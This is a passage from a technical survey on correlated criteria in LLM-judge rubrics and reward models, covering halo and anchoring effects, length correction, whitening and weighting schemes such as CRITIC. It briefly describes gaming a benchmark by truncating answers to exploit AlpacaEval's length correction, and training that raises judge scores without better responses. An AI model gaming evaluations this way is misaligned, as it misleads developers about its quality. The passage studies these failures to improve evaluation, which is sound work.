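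The remaining 0.16 is not surprising, because the judge reads the same essay in every call and can form much the same impression each time. The general impression $g$ can be split into a stable part $h$, which returns in every call, and a part $c$ that belongs to one call, including the influence of marks the judge has already given. The halo's contribution to the covariance between two criteria is then

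$$a_1 a_2\,[\text{Var}(h) + \text{Var}(c)] \ \text{ in one call}, \qquad a_1 a_2\,\text{Var}(h) \ \text{ in separate calls}.$$

By this reasoning, about half of the residual halo in Sunkavalli's test came from scoring all the criteria in a single call, and scoring them separately removed that half. A judge's consistent preference for formal prose would still affect the score in each separate call.

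Extra noise could also lower the correlation, if judges are less careful when they see a criterion out of context. For noise alone to reduce the correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, it would have to add nearly as much variance as the residuals already had. The separate scores would then be much less reliable, which a developer can check by repeating the calls.

Feuer and colleagues (2025) also had judges score each criterion in isolation, and report that the scores changed dramatically while the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They conclude that asking for all the scores at once did not cause the problems they had found. This is compatible with Sunkavalli's result, because a procedure can change the correlation between scores for single responses without changing the order of the models. In the next table, a judge scores four answers from each of two models.

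| Invented marks | Correctness | Style | Correlation within the model | Average marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, one call | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 1 | 4 and 4 |
| Model Q, one call | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Model P, separate calls | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Model Q, separate calls | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 and 2 |

Scoring each criterion in a separate call lowers every average by one mark and removes the correlation between the two criteria within each model, but model P stays one mark ahead of model Q on both. Training labels can still change, because P's second answer beats its third on both criteria when they are scored in one call, but the two answers have the same total when the calls are separate.

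The stable ranking is also a weak test of halo. The isolated scores covered only correctness, conciseness and style. The models differ so much in capability that a change of procedure would have to distort these scores severely to reverse their order. If a judge's stable impression $h$ includes a taste for a certain style, that taste will produce the same ranking under both procedures. Comparing models of similar capability would be more informative.

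### Accuracy with single criteria and whole rubrics

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two procedures with newer judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge scored texts from nine sets of human-labelled examples, first with a separate request for each criterion, then with one request for the whole rubric. The wording of the criteria and the order of the answer options were the same both times.

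The three judges and nine sets gave 27 comparisons of accuracy, meaning agreement with the human labels. In 16 of them, Rao and Callison-Burch could conclude that the difference was within 5 percentage points. Seven were inconclusive, and the other four showed a statistically significant difference before correction for the number of comparisons.

| Judge | Texts | Accuracy, single criteria | Change with whole rubric |
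|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 14.1% | +5.9 points |
| Gemini | Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 29.8% | +6.1 points |
| Luna | Long answers to questions (LFQA) | 71.6% | −5.3 points |
| Gemini | Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 54.6% | −4.5 points |

After the correction, only the two gains on essays remained significant in Rao and Callison-Burch's main test. So scoring one criterion at a time had no general advantage in accuracy, although they had chosen it as their main procedure partly to avoid halo effects.

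Accuracy measured this way can't show which procedure has less halo, because the human labels may also contain a halo effect. If people gave an essay's grammar a 4 instead of the 3 it deserved because they liked the essay, a judge that also gives a 4 counts as more accurate than one that gives a 3. Scoring all the criteria together could then raise agreement with people by reproducing their errors.

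Luna's essay scores hint that using the whole rubric drew its marks together. When Luna scored one criterion at a time, its accuracy was 44.6% on cohesion, 13.2% on syntax, 12.0% on vocabulary and 7.8% on phraseology. With the whole rubric, accuracy on cohesion fell to 32.6%, while the others rose to 30.6%, 26.0% and 19.4%. This pattern would result if Luna marked some traits too harshly when it saw them alone and a shared impression pulled all the marks toward a middle level. Seeing all the traits side by side might also have helped Luna understand the scale better, but that would explain the gains more easily than the loss on cohesion.

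Scoring each criterion in a separate request took 5,003 requests instead of 1,021, but it cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek. Much of the cost comes from the text that a judge writes about each criterion, which it has to write whether the criteria are scored separately or together.

A developer could go further and give each criterion to a different model, much as Lai and colleagues gave single criteria to different groups of people. Different models' errors may be too alike for this to work well. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers without writing text. On the sets with graded scales, they compared Jev's most confident errors with the three judges' verdicts on the same items. The judges repeated the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected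 if their errors were independent.

### Anchoring, order and layout

In a single call, a judge writes its scores one after another, so each score becomes part of the text it uses to decide the next. This allows anchoring, in which an estimate stays too close to a number the judge has already seen. *Large Language Models Are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) reports such anchoring between a judge's scores for different attributes. Rao and Callison-Burch cite this paper as one reason for judging criteria separately.

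Malberg and colleagues tested anchoring outside of rating tasks. They asked models what percentage of a resource to allocate. In one version, they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than a given figure, such as 87%. Nineteen of the 20 models showed anchoring on average, and the mean anchoring score was 0.41, slightly higher than for the halo effect. Similarly, a helpfulness score of 5 could plausibly raise the honesty score that follows it.

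A developer can measure how an earlier mark affects a later one by keeping the response the same and changing only the earlier mark. For example, one call could include a helpfulness mark of 2 and another a mark of 5, both chosen at random, before asking about honesty. If average honesty is 3.2 in the first case and 4.1 in the second, the earlier mark caused the 0.9 difference. The response isn't edited, so editing errors can't affect the result. The prompt should say that the mark is random, because a judge might otherwise reasonably treat it as another reader's opinion.

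The order of the criteria matters for the same reason. If helpfulness is always scored first, its score can influence the honesty score but not the other way round. Randomizing the order shows whether a criterion's scores depend on its position, and it prevents the same criterion from always influencing the others. It doesn't make the scores independent, because earlier scores can still influence later ones in any order.

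The same experiment works with people if a developer randomly assigns raters to different orders or forms. A form that shows all the criteria for one response together makes it easy to tick the same box in every row. If raters judge all the responses for honesty before starting on helpfulness, they have to reread each response and are less likely to remember their earlier mark. They may still remember whether they liked the response, so this should reduce the halo effect but not remove it. Rating one criterion at a time also takes longer, and tired raters may rely on general impressions.

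Changing the layout can affect judges' strictness as well as halo. On the same Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five separate ones. This shifted judges' strictness by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, making some judges stricter and others more lenient. Rewording the rubric hardly changed the ranking of judges by strictness in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the two rankings), but it changed the ranking more in English (tau of 0.56). A developer who changes the format should therefore rescore old responses before comparing them with new ones.

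Telling raters to keep the criteria apart is easy, but it is a weak remedy. In 2025, Feuer and colleagues gave their judges this instruction, but the marks for most criteria still correlated very strongly. Malberg and colleagues describe the halo effect as notably persistent. They cite "Forewarned is not forearmed", a 1981 study of people whose title also suggests that warnings are not enough.

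## Corrections that remove the shared part of the scores

Scoring each criterion in a separate call still leaves some correlation between the scores, so a developer may also want to correct them afterward. One way is to estimate what the scores have in common and subtract it. This is safest when the developer can measure the shared part and doesn't want to reward it, and riskier when the shared part is a quality the developer values.

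### Subtracting verbosity

The reward model that Wang and colleagues built to predict 19 qualities, called ArmoRM, includes a verbosity score. The weights it applies to the qualities can't be negative, so no choice of weights could cancel the advantage that long responses have on the other qualities. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each score before weighting:

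$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

They choose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted score no longer correlates with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. For ordinary correlation, the value follows from setting the covariance to zero:

$$\text{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}}) - \lambda_i\,\text{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}})}{\text{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})}.$$

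With standardized scores, $\lambda_i$ is the correlation with verbosity. Suppose helpfulness and honesty, which correlate at 0.9 in the running example, correlate with verbosity at 0.6 and 0.5. The adjustment lowers their covariance from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 and their variances from 1 to 0.64 and 0.75. They still correlate at 0.87, because most of their overlap has causes other than verbosity. If harmlessness is uncorrelated with verbosity, the share of the composite's variance that comes from helpfulness and honesty falls from 79% to 72%.

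If several scores have zero covariance with verbosity, so does any fixed weighted sum of them. Wang and colleagues used rank correlation instead, which doesn't add up in this way, so the total can still favour long responses even if no single adjusted score does. ArmoRM's weights also change from prompt to prompt, and so does the total deduction for verbosity.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the simpler reward model it was built on scored 83.6. Wang and colleagues did not test the verbosity adjustment separately, so the gain could come entirely from the other changes.

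### Controlling for length in model comparisons

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a model judge compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected its verdicts by estimating how often a model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fitted an equation that, with a fixed baseline, amounts to

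$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{d}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength, $d$ is the difference in length from the baseline's response, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The remaining symbols are coefficients for how strongly length and difficulty affect this model's results. The tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero to get the corrected win rate. If the terms for strength and difficulty add up to −0.4 and length adds 0.76, the predicted chance of winning is 59% with the length term and 40% without it.

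The correction made the benchmark harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed, its original win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on responses, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for that rise is weaker (p = 0.07).

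Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the correction. They cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Limiting the size of the length term reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate. The regression can't reliably separate responses that lost because they were short from responses that lost because they left out the answer.

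### Training a reward model to ignore length

A developer could also subtract a fixed penalty for each word from the reward while training a language model. *ODIN* (2024) notes that the relationship between reward and length changes during training because the model's responses change. A penalty that fits at the start can therefore be wrong later. The same could happen to ArmoRM's adjustment, which Wang and colleagues fitted to responses from older models.

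For *ODIN*, the researchers gave a reward model two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length, and trained their sum to predict human preferences. They added a penalty for each response,

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L),$$

where $L$ is the response's length and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of training examples. The penalty is smallest when the quality output doesn't correlate with length and the length output correlates with it perfectly. The researchers then discarded the length output and trained language models on the quality output alone.

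The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The correction looks less complete when the results are split by which response was longer. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, and the last row of the table is calculated from that figure and the two rows above it.

| | Ordinary reward model | Quality output of ODIN |
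|---|---|---|
| Correct when people preferred the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Correct when people preferred the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Chose the longer response, all pairs | about 78% | about 73% |

The quality output still ranked the longer response higher more often than people did, even though it had almost no correlation with length. This may be because each batch mixed responses to many prompts, which can hide a correlation with length among responses to the same prompt.

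Eight college students preferred responses from language models trained with *ODIN* to responses of the same average length from models trained with an ordinary reward model and a fixed length penalty. Their rating guidelines included brevity, which may have favoured a method designed to discourage padding, although matching the average lengths should have limited this effect.

### Finding a shared nuisance without naming it

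These methods require the developer to name the unwanted influence first. A newer method, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), looks for unnamed influences that several model judges share. It uses one score from each of many judges, whereas double counting involves several criteria, but the statistical problem is similar.

Zhao and colleagues split the inverse covariance matrix of the judges' scores into direct links between a few judges and a small number of factors that affect many judges. One version of the method, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest shared factor as true quality and the others as nuisances. In a set of peer reviews, one of these nuisance factors had a rank correlation of 0.49 with review length, although the method was not set up to look for length.

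The tests used 11 to 20 small models as judges. On UltraFeedback, the method's average error was 26.8% lower than that of majority voting, but only 9% lower than that of a plain average of the judges' scores. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with graded scores. On six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences, it beat every older method on only two. On one of the other four, it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the plain average. A second version, designed for such data, beat every older method on five of the six.

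The main risk is the assumption that the strongest shared factor is quality. If every judge's scores depend more on length than on accuracy, the method will treat length as quality and accuracy as a nuisance factor. When the assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of human ratings. The assumption would also fail if the method were applied to criteria instead of judges. In the running example, the strongest factor is what helpfulness and honesty share, so a score based on it would ignore harmlessness.

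### When length carries useful content

If a user asks about a drug's side effects, an answer that lists six is longer than one that lists two, and probably better. A correction that removes all correlation with length also removes the credit for the extra four. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the developer wants to compare responses as if they were equally long.

Suppose that each additional standard deviation of length comes with 0.3 standard deviations of real helpfulness, and that raters add an undeserved 0.2 for the length itself. The regression slope is then 0.5, and ArmoRM's rule subtracts all of it, although only 0.2 is error. A developer could estimate the 0.2 by padding responses with text that adds no information and measuring how much the helpfulness score rises. Subtracting only that amount would preserve the credit for real content, as long as padding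 affects scores in the same way as ordinary length.

Another option is to state the expected length in the instruction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests leave this length unclear and that stating it removes the ambiguity. It also shows that the corrected AlpacaEval score still depends on length. One model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

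### Subtracting one criterion from another

A developer might try the same method on two criteria, keeping helpfulness as it is and adding only the part of honesty that helpfulness doesn't predict. This is called residualization. In the running example, the best straight-line prediction of honesty is 0.9 times helpfulness, so the residual is

$$e = x_{\text{honest}} - 0.9\,x_{\text{helpful}}.$$

The residual doesn't correlate with helpfulness, so it seems safe to add the two. But the total is

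$$x_{\text{helpful}} + e = 0.1\,x_{\text{helpful}} + x_{\text{honest}}.$$

The developer meant to count helpfulness in full and only what honesty adds to it. But in terms of the original scores, helpfulness now has a weight of 0.1 and honesty a weight of 1, and the total correlates at 0.999 with honesty alone.

Rescaling the residual makes this worse. Its variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so a developer who wants both parts to have equal variance would divide it by √0.19, or about 0.44, which makes the weight on helpfulness negative.

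| Total | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness + residual honesty | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Helpfulness + rescaled residual honesty | −1.06 | 2.29 |
| Honesty + residual helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Honesty + rescaled residual helpfulness | 2.29 | −1.06 |

With the weights in the second row, making a response more helpful without changing its honesty lowers its total. Training a model on this score would teach it to be less helpful. Reversing the order makes extra honesty lower the total instead. The correlation of 0.9 is the same in both directions, so it gives no reason to prefer either order.

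The residual measures how honest a response is compared with other responses that are equally helpful, which makes the result less strange. A response one standard deviation above average on honesty and two above on helpfulness has a residual of −0.8, although it is more honest than most. Residuals can help people find such responses and read them, but they shouldn't replace the honesty score in a composite.

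### The dispute over removing the overall impression

Personnel psychologists argued over a similar correction in the 1980s. Frank Landy and three colleagues proposed in 1980 that halo be removed by partialling out the rater's overall impression, which means using an overall rating to predict each specific rating and keeping only the residual. According to *Obtaining “Purer” or “Poorer” Criteria for Test Validation* (Nathan and Tippins, 1987), Landy's group claimed that this would give purer measures of performance for checking whether hiring tests work.

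The psychologists Harvey, Hulin and Murphy criticized the method in 1982. In *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo*, Murphy argued that the method implies that any correlation between specific ratings and overall performance is error. But good workers are often good at several parts of a job. Murphy concluded that the method inevitably removes some true variance along with the halo, and also objected to its unit of analysis. Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982) replied to all three critics in *Statistical control of halo*.

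Suppose a specific rating and an overall rating each combine the worker's real general performance (variance 0.5), the rater's private liking (0.3), and a part unique to that rating (0.2). The two ratings then correlate at 0.8, and the method subtracts 0.8 times the overall rating from the specific one, which removes true variance in performance along with the variance due to liking.

| Source of variance in the specific rating (invented data) | Before | After |
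|---|---|---|
| Real general performance | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Rater's private liking | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Part unique to the specific rating | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Part unique to the overall rating | 0 | 0.13 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The method removes 96% of the liking and 96% of the real general performance, and can't separate them because both enter the overall rating in the same way. It also adds to the corrected rating anything that affected only the overall rating. Suppose a hiring test correlates at 0.50 with real general performance and is unrelated to everything else in the ratings. It then correlates at 0.35 with the original rating but only 0.12 with the corrected one, so a company could wrongly conclude that the test hardly predicts performance.

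*Control of Halo Error* (1985) repeats the warning about true variance and proposes treating halo as a suppressor variable instead. A suppressor improves a prediction by cancelling an irrelevant part of another predictor. A multiple regression against an outside measure of performance determines how much of the overall rating to subtract. If the overall rating reflected only how much the rater liked the person, the regression would give it a negative weight. In the example above, the regression would give the overall and specific ratings the same positive weight, because both are equally good evidence of performance.

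A developer could apply this to AI responses that can be checked independently, such as against a known correct answer. Without such a check, subtracting an overall score from the ratings for truthfulness or honesty has the flaw that Murphy described.

### Whitening and the error bound

Residualization treats one criterion as primary. Whitening treats them all alike, by turning the scores into new ones that don't correlate with each other and have equal variance. Shen and colleagues use it to weight the criteria in their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition. The ratio of signal to error described earlier comes from their upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong response, which in full is

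$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right),$$

with $w$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ again standing for the weights, the signals and the covariances of the errors. The table applies this limit to equally weighted criteria that each favour the better response 65% of the time.

| Number of criteria | Limit if errors are uncorrelated | Limit if errors correlate at 0.3 |
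|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 86% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 85% |

Using many independent criteria can make mistakes very rare, but correlated errors remove nearly all of that benefit. The upper limit on the error rate can also be very loose. A guarantee that the error rate is at most 86% is useless, because picking at random is wrong only 50% of the time. Weights that lower the limit therefore don't necessarily reduce the number of mistakes.

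The weights that lower the limit most are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but $\mu$ is unknown without labels that say which response is better. Shen and colleagues get around this by assuming that each whitened score carries a positive signal and that there is no reason to expect any of them to carry more than another. Under that assumption, they show that the safest choice is to add the whitened scores equally, which in terms of the original criteria means

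$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. If each original criterion had an equally strong signal instead, the best weights would be $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, known as inverse-covariance weights.

The two formulas look alike but have different effects. The table shows the results of both for the running example and for the earlier comparison between response A (more helpful and honest than average, but less harmless) and response B (average on everything).

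| | Weight on helpfulness and on honesty | Weight on harmlessness | Pair's share of variance | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33 each | 0.33 | 79% | 0.17 |
| Whitened uniform weights | 0.30 each | 0.41 | 67% | −0.02 |
| Inverse-covariance weights | 0.26 each | 0.49 | 51% | −0.22 |

Whitened uniform weights give helpfulness and honesty, the correlated pair, two thirds of the variance, the same share they would have if all three criteria were uncorrelated. This removes the extra influence that comes from correlation, but helpfulness and honesty still count as two criteria. Inverse-covariance weights give the pair a share of $2/(3+r)$, where $r$ is their correlation. This share falls from two thirds when the two are uncorrelated to one half when they are identical.

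The difference is larger for a rubric with many near-duplicates. If seven criteria correlate at 0.99 and an eighth is unrelated to them, the seven account for 98% of the combined score's variance under equal weights, 88% under whitened uniform weights and 50% under inverse-covariance weights. Whitening such a rubric does not make the seven count as one criterion, but 88% is the intended result if the developer values them as seven separate qualities.

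The assumption about signals can also fail. In the running example, the whitened scores carry equal signals only if helpfulness's and honesty's signals are each 38% stronger than harmlessness's, and the correlations don't show that they are. If honesty's signal is less than about 63% as strong as helpfulness's, the whitened honesty score has a negative signal, even though both original criteria have positive signals.

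### Results of Recursive Rubric Decomposition

In the full method, a language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, then writes a rubric. If more than two of the responses satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The method then drops new criteria that repeat existing ones or that score responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, higher than those from GPT-4o. After rejecting 15 proposals, it stops proposing criteria and applies the weights.

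Shen and colleagues tested this on 350 response pairs from JudgeBench, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and on about 10,200 human preferences from the PPE benchmark. The table shows how often each judge picked the better response.

| Rubric and weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
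| Simple rubric, written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Simple rubric, written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Full method, uniform weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Full method, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Full method, whitened uniform weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, the new rubrics account for 14.4 points of the 17.7-point improvement over no rubric, and whitening accounts for the other 3.3. Those 3.3 points amount to about 12 of the 350 pairs, and whitening's lead over weights chosen by a language model is about three pairs. The PPE results are stronger evidence for whitening because PPE is much larger and the three weightings ranked in the same order in all four columns.

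Another test fits the theory better. When Shen and colleagues let the method continue until it had rejected 20 proposals, accuracy with uniform weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy with whitened weights hardly changed, at 73.1%. They attribute the fall to noise from additional correlated criteria. The choice of sample responses mattered much more than the weights, though. Using samples from GPT-4o alone, instead of from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lowered accuracy with whitened weights from 73.3% to 62.3%.

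Whitening also helped when Shen and colleagues used the rubrics to train two small models. On BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training, 81.3% after training with uniform weights and 82.8% with whitened weights. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 67.0%, 68.6% and 71.1%. They also report that the training reward for Qwen3-4B rose by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. That comparison is weaker evidence, because each method measured the reward with its own rubrics, and some rubrics are easier to improve on than others.

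These experiments support giving correlated criteria less weight, but not this formula in particular. Shen and colleagues did not report results for inverse-covariance weights, so it remains unclear whether counting the pair as two thirds of the total works better than counting it as half.

### How whitening magnifies small differences

To give every direction equal variance, whitening has to stretch the directions in which responses hardly differ. In the running example, the difference between helpfulness and honesty has an eigenvalue of only 0.1, so whitening multiplies it by 1/√0.1, or about 3.2. It shrinks what the two have in common by a factor of about 1.4. The whitened helpfulness score is

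$$1.94\,x_{\text{helpful}} - 1.22\,x_{\text{honest}},$$

and whitened honesty is the same with the two scores exchanged.

| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Whitened helpfulness | Whitened honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Response D | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.36 | 0.09 |

The original scores for C and D are nearly the same, but D's whitened scores look like those of a helpful response with only average honesty. The difference between C and D could easily be a rating error. If each score has a reliability of 0.92 and the errors are unrelated, noise accounts for 80% of the variance in the difference between helpfulness and honesty scores, and whitening magnifies this noise along with any real difference.

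Adding the whitened scores with equal weights avoids the problem in this example, because the stretched difference raises one score as much as it lowers the other. The problem returns if the developer weights the scores unequally. For example, doubling the weight on honesty after whitening gives helpfulness a weight of −0.49 in the total, so a higher helpfulness rating lowers the total even though every weight the developer chose was positive.

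Inverse-covariance weights are even more sensitive to small changes in the correlations. If honesty also correlates with harmlessness at 0.1, and nothing else changes, honesty's weight falls from 0.26 to zero. At a correlation of 0.3 it is −0.83, with the three weights still adding up to one. With whitened uniform weights, honesty's weight falls less, from 0.30 to 0.25 at a correlation of 0.1 and to 0.09 at 0.3.

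A developer therefore needs many responses to estimate the correlations, especially when two criteria are near-duplicates. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error in the whitening matrix, and this limit grows quickly as the smallest eigenvalue shrinks. When the correlation between helpfulness and honesty rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the limit becomes about 32 times as large for the same error in the estimated covariances.

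## Corrections that reweight, merge or drop criteria

A developer can keep the original criterion scores, which whitening and residualization replace, and instead adjust their weights, merge overlapping criteria or drop some. The composite is then still a sum of scores that people recognize. However, it is hard to decide how much a group of overlapping criteria should count in total.

### Weights from components and factors

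One statistical rule takes its weights from the first principal component. In the running example, helpfulness and honesty each get half the weight and harmlessness gets none, which makes the double counting worse.

Factor-based weighting avoids this by grouping the criteria that share a factor and weighting the factors. If the two factors get equal weight, harmlessness gets 1/2, and helpfulness and honesty get 1/4 each. The OECD handbook, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes another version that weights each factor by the share of variance it explains. The factor behind helpfulness and honesty explains 1.9 of the 2.9 units of variance the two factors cover, so the pair gets about 66% of the weight.

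The table compares these rules to equal weighting and to CRITIC, which is explained below. The last column uses responses A and B from earlier. A is more helpful and honest than average but less harmless, and B is average on all three criteria.

| Rule | Weight on helpfulness and on honesty | Weight on harmlessness | Pair's share of variance | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.50 each | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
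| Equal weights | 0.33 each | 0.33 | 79% | 0.17 |
| Factors weighted by explained variance | 0.33 each | 0.34 | 77% | 0.14 |
| CRITIC | 0.26 each | 0.48 | 53% | −0.19 |
| Equal weight per factor | 0.25 each | 0.50 | 49% | −0.25 |

Weighting factors by explained variance changes almost nothing, because a factor explains more variance when more criteria measure it. If a rubric had eight criteria, seven of them identical and one unrelated, the factor behind the identical seven would explain seven eighths of the variance and get seven eighths of the weight, the same as with no correction.

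The OECD handbook warns that weights from factor analysis correct only for overlapping information and do not measure an indicator's theoretical importance. It also notes that the method can't produce weights if the indicators don't correlate. Even giving each factor equal weight assumes that the factors matter equally. That assumption suits a developer who regards helpfulness and honesty as one quality, but not a developer who values them separately.

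### CRITIC and MatrixReward

CRITIC, which Danae Diakoulaki and two colleagues published in 1995, gives a criterion more weight if its scores vary widely and if they correlate weakly with the other criteria:

$$w_k \propto \sigma_k \sum_{\ell \neq k} (1 - r_{k\ell}),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of criterion $k$ and $r_{k\ell}$ is its correlation with criterion $\ell$. With equal spreads, helpfulness scores (1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0) = 1.1 in the running example, honesty also scores 1.1, and harmlessness scores 2. Dividing by the total of 4.2 gives 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48.

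The formula gives noise as much weight as a distinct quality. If the harmlessness scores were random numbers, they would also be uncorrelated with the other scores and get a weight of 0.48. If a developer added a fourth criterion with random scores, it would get 0.29, the same as harmlessness, while helpfulness and honesty would get 0.21 each.

The correction also weakens as the rubric grows, because each criterion's score adds up its differences from all the others. If two criteria are exact copies and all the rest are unrelated and equally spread, the zero difference between the copies lowers their scores by a smaller proportion as more criteria are added.

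| Number of criteria | Copies' total weight, no correction | With CRITIC | If merged into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 20% | 18% | 11% |

In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used CRITIC to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,560 prompts from UltraFeedback. (This is not the group behind Recursive Rubric Decomposition.) For each prompt, a language model wrote three to five criteria and rated the importance of each from 1 to 3. Qwen3-8B then wrote eight responses, and a model judge compared every pair of responses on every criterion. A response's score on a criterion was the share of comparisons it won, with a tie counting as half a win.

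They applied CRITIC to these win rates and mixed the resulting weights with the stated importance weights, using a formula that sets the proportions separately for each group of responses. If every criterion has the same stated importance, the formula uses only the CRITIC weights, so a developer who deliberately chose equal weights would have no influence on the result.

The reward is also not a weighted sum. It depends on how far a response's weighted scores are from the best and the worst scores that any of the eight responses achieved:

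$$\text{reward} = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-},$$

where $D^+$ is the distance from the best scores and $D^-$ the distance from the worst. The table shows how the trained model did, on average, across four benchmarks of open-ended questions and writing tasks.

| Weights and reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| CRITIC mixed with stated importance, distance reward | 63.0 |
| Weights from principal components mixed with stated importance, distance reward | 62.2 |
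| Weights from spread alone mixed with stated importance, distance reward | 61.5 |
| Stated importance only, distance reward | 60.2 |
| CRITIC mixed with stated importance, weighted average of win rates | 59.8 |

Adding CRITIC raised the average by 2.8 points. Much of that may come from favouring criteria on which the responses differed, since weights based on spread alone gained 1.2 points. The remaining 1.6 points are a rough estimate of what the correlations added, because the two methods also measure spread differently. In the last row, which matters most for ordinary composites, the model trained with the same CRITIC weights but a plain weighted average did slightly worse than the one with stated importance and the distance reward, so the test doesn't show that CRITIC improves a weighted sum.

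The same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged the responses in training and on the benchmarks. If its verdicts favor a certain style, training on them would raise the benchmark scores without making the responses better in other respects.

Weights estimated from so few responses may also be unreliable. With only eight, two unrelated criteria will correlate beyond ±0.7 about 5% of the time. Spread is also a questionable basis for weighting harmlessness. Shen, Liu and colleagues rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1. If four of the eight responses are helpful and four aren't, the standard deviation for helpfulness is 0.50. If one is dangerous and seven are safe, the standard deviation for harmlessness is 0.33, so harmlessness loses a third of its relative weight in a case where it may matter a great deal.

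### Comparing the importance of criteria

Yang and colleagues set the weights by using a language model, usually GPT-4.1, to judge which criterion in each pair matters more, given the prompt and the rubric. The model compares each pair in both orders, and one criterion counts as more important only if both answers agree. Its weight should then be a fixed multiple of the other's, such as double. The final weights come from the principal eigenvector of the table of these ratios, so that they fit the comparisons as a whole.

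The comparisons can contradict one another. If helpfulness beats honesty, honesty beats harmlessness and harmlessness beats helpfulness, no set of weights can fit all three comparisons. When the table is too inconsistent, GPT-4.1 is shown its earlier answers and reasons and compares every pair again. The new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

This method doesn't necessarily correct for overlap. If GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as equally important, each would get a weight of 1/3, and helpfulness and honesty would still account for 79% of the variance. If it rated harmlessness as twice as important as each of the other two, harmlessness would get 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. Weighting each factor equally gives the same weights, but here they reflect a judgment that harmlessness matters more than helpfulness. GPT-4.1 can see the whole rubric and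 might rate a repeated criterion lower, but the formula itself doesn't lower the total weight of a repeated requirement.

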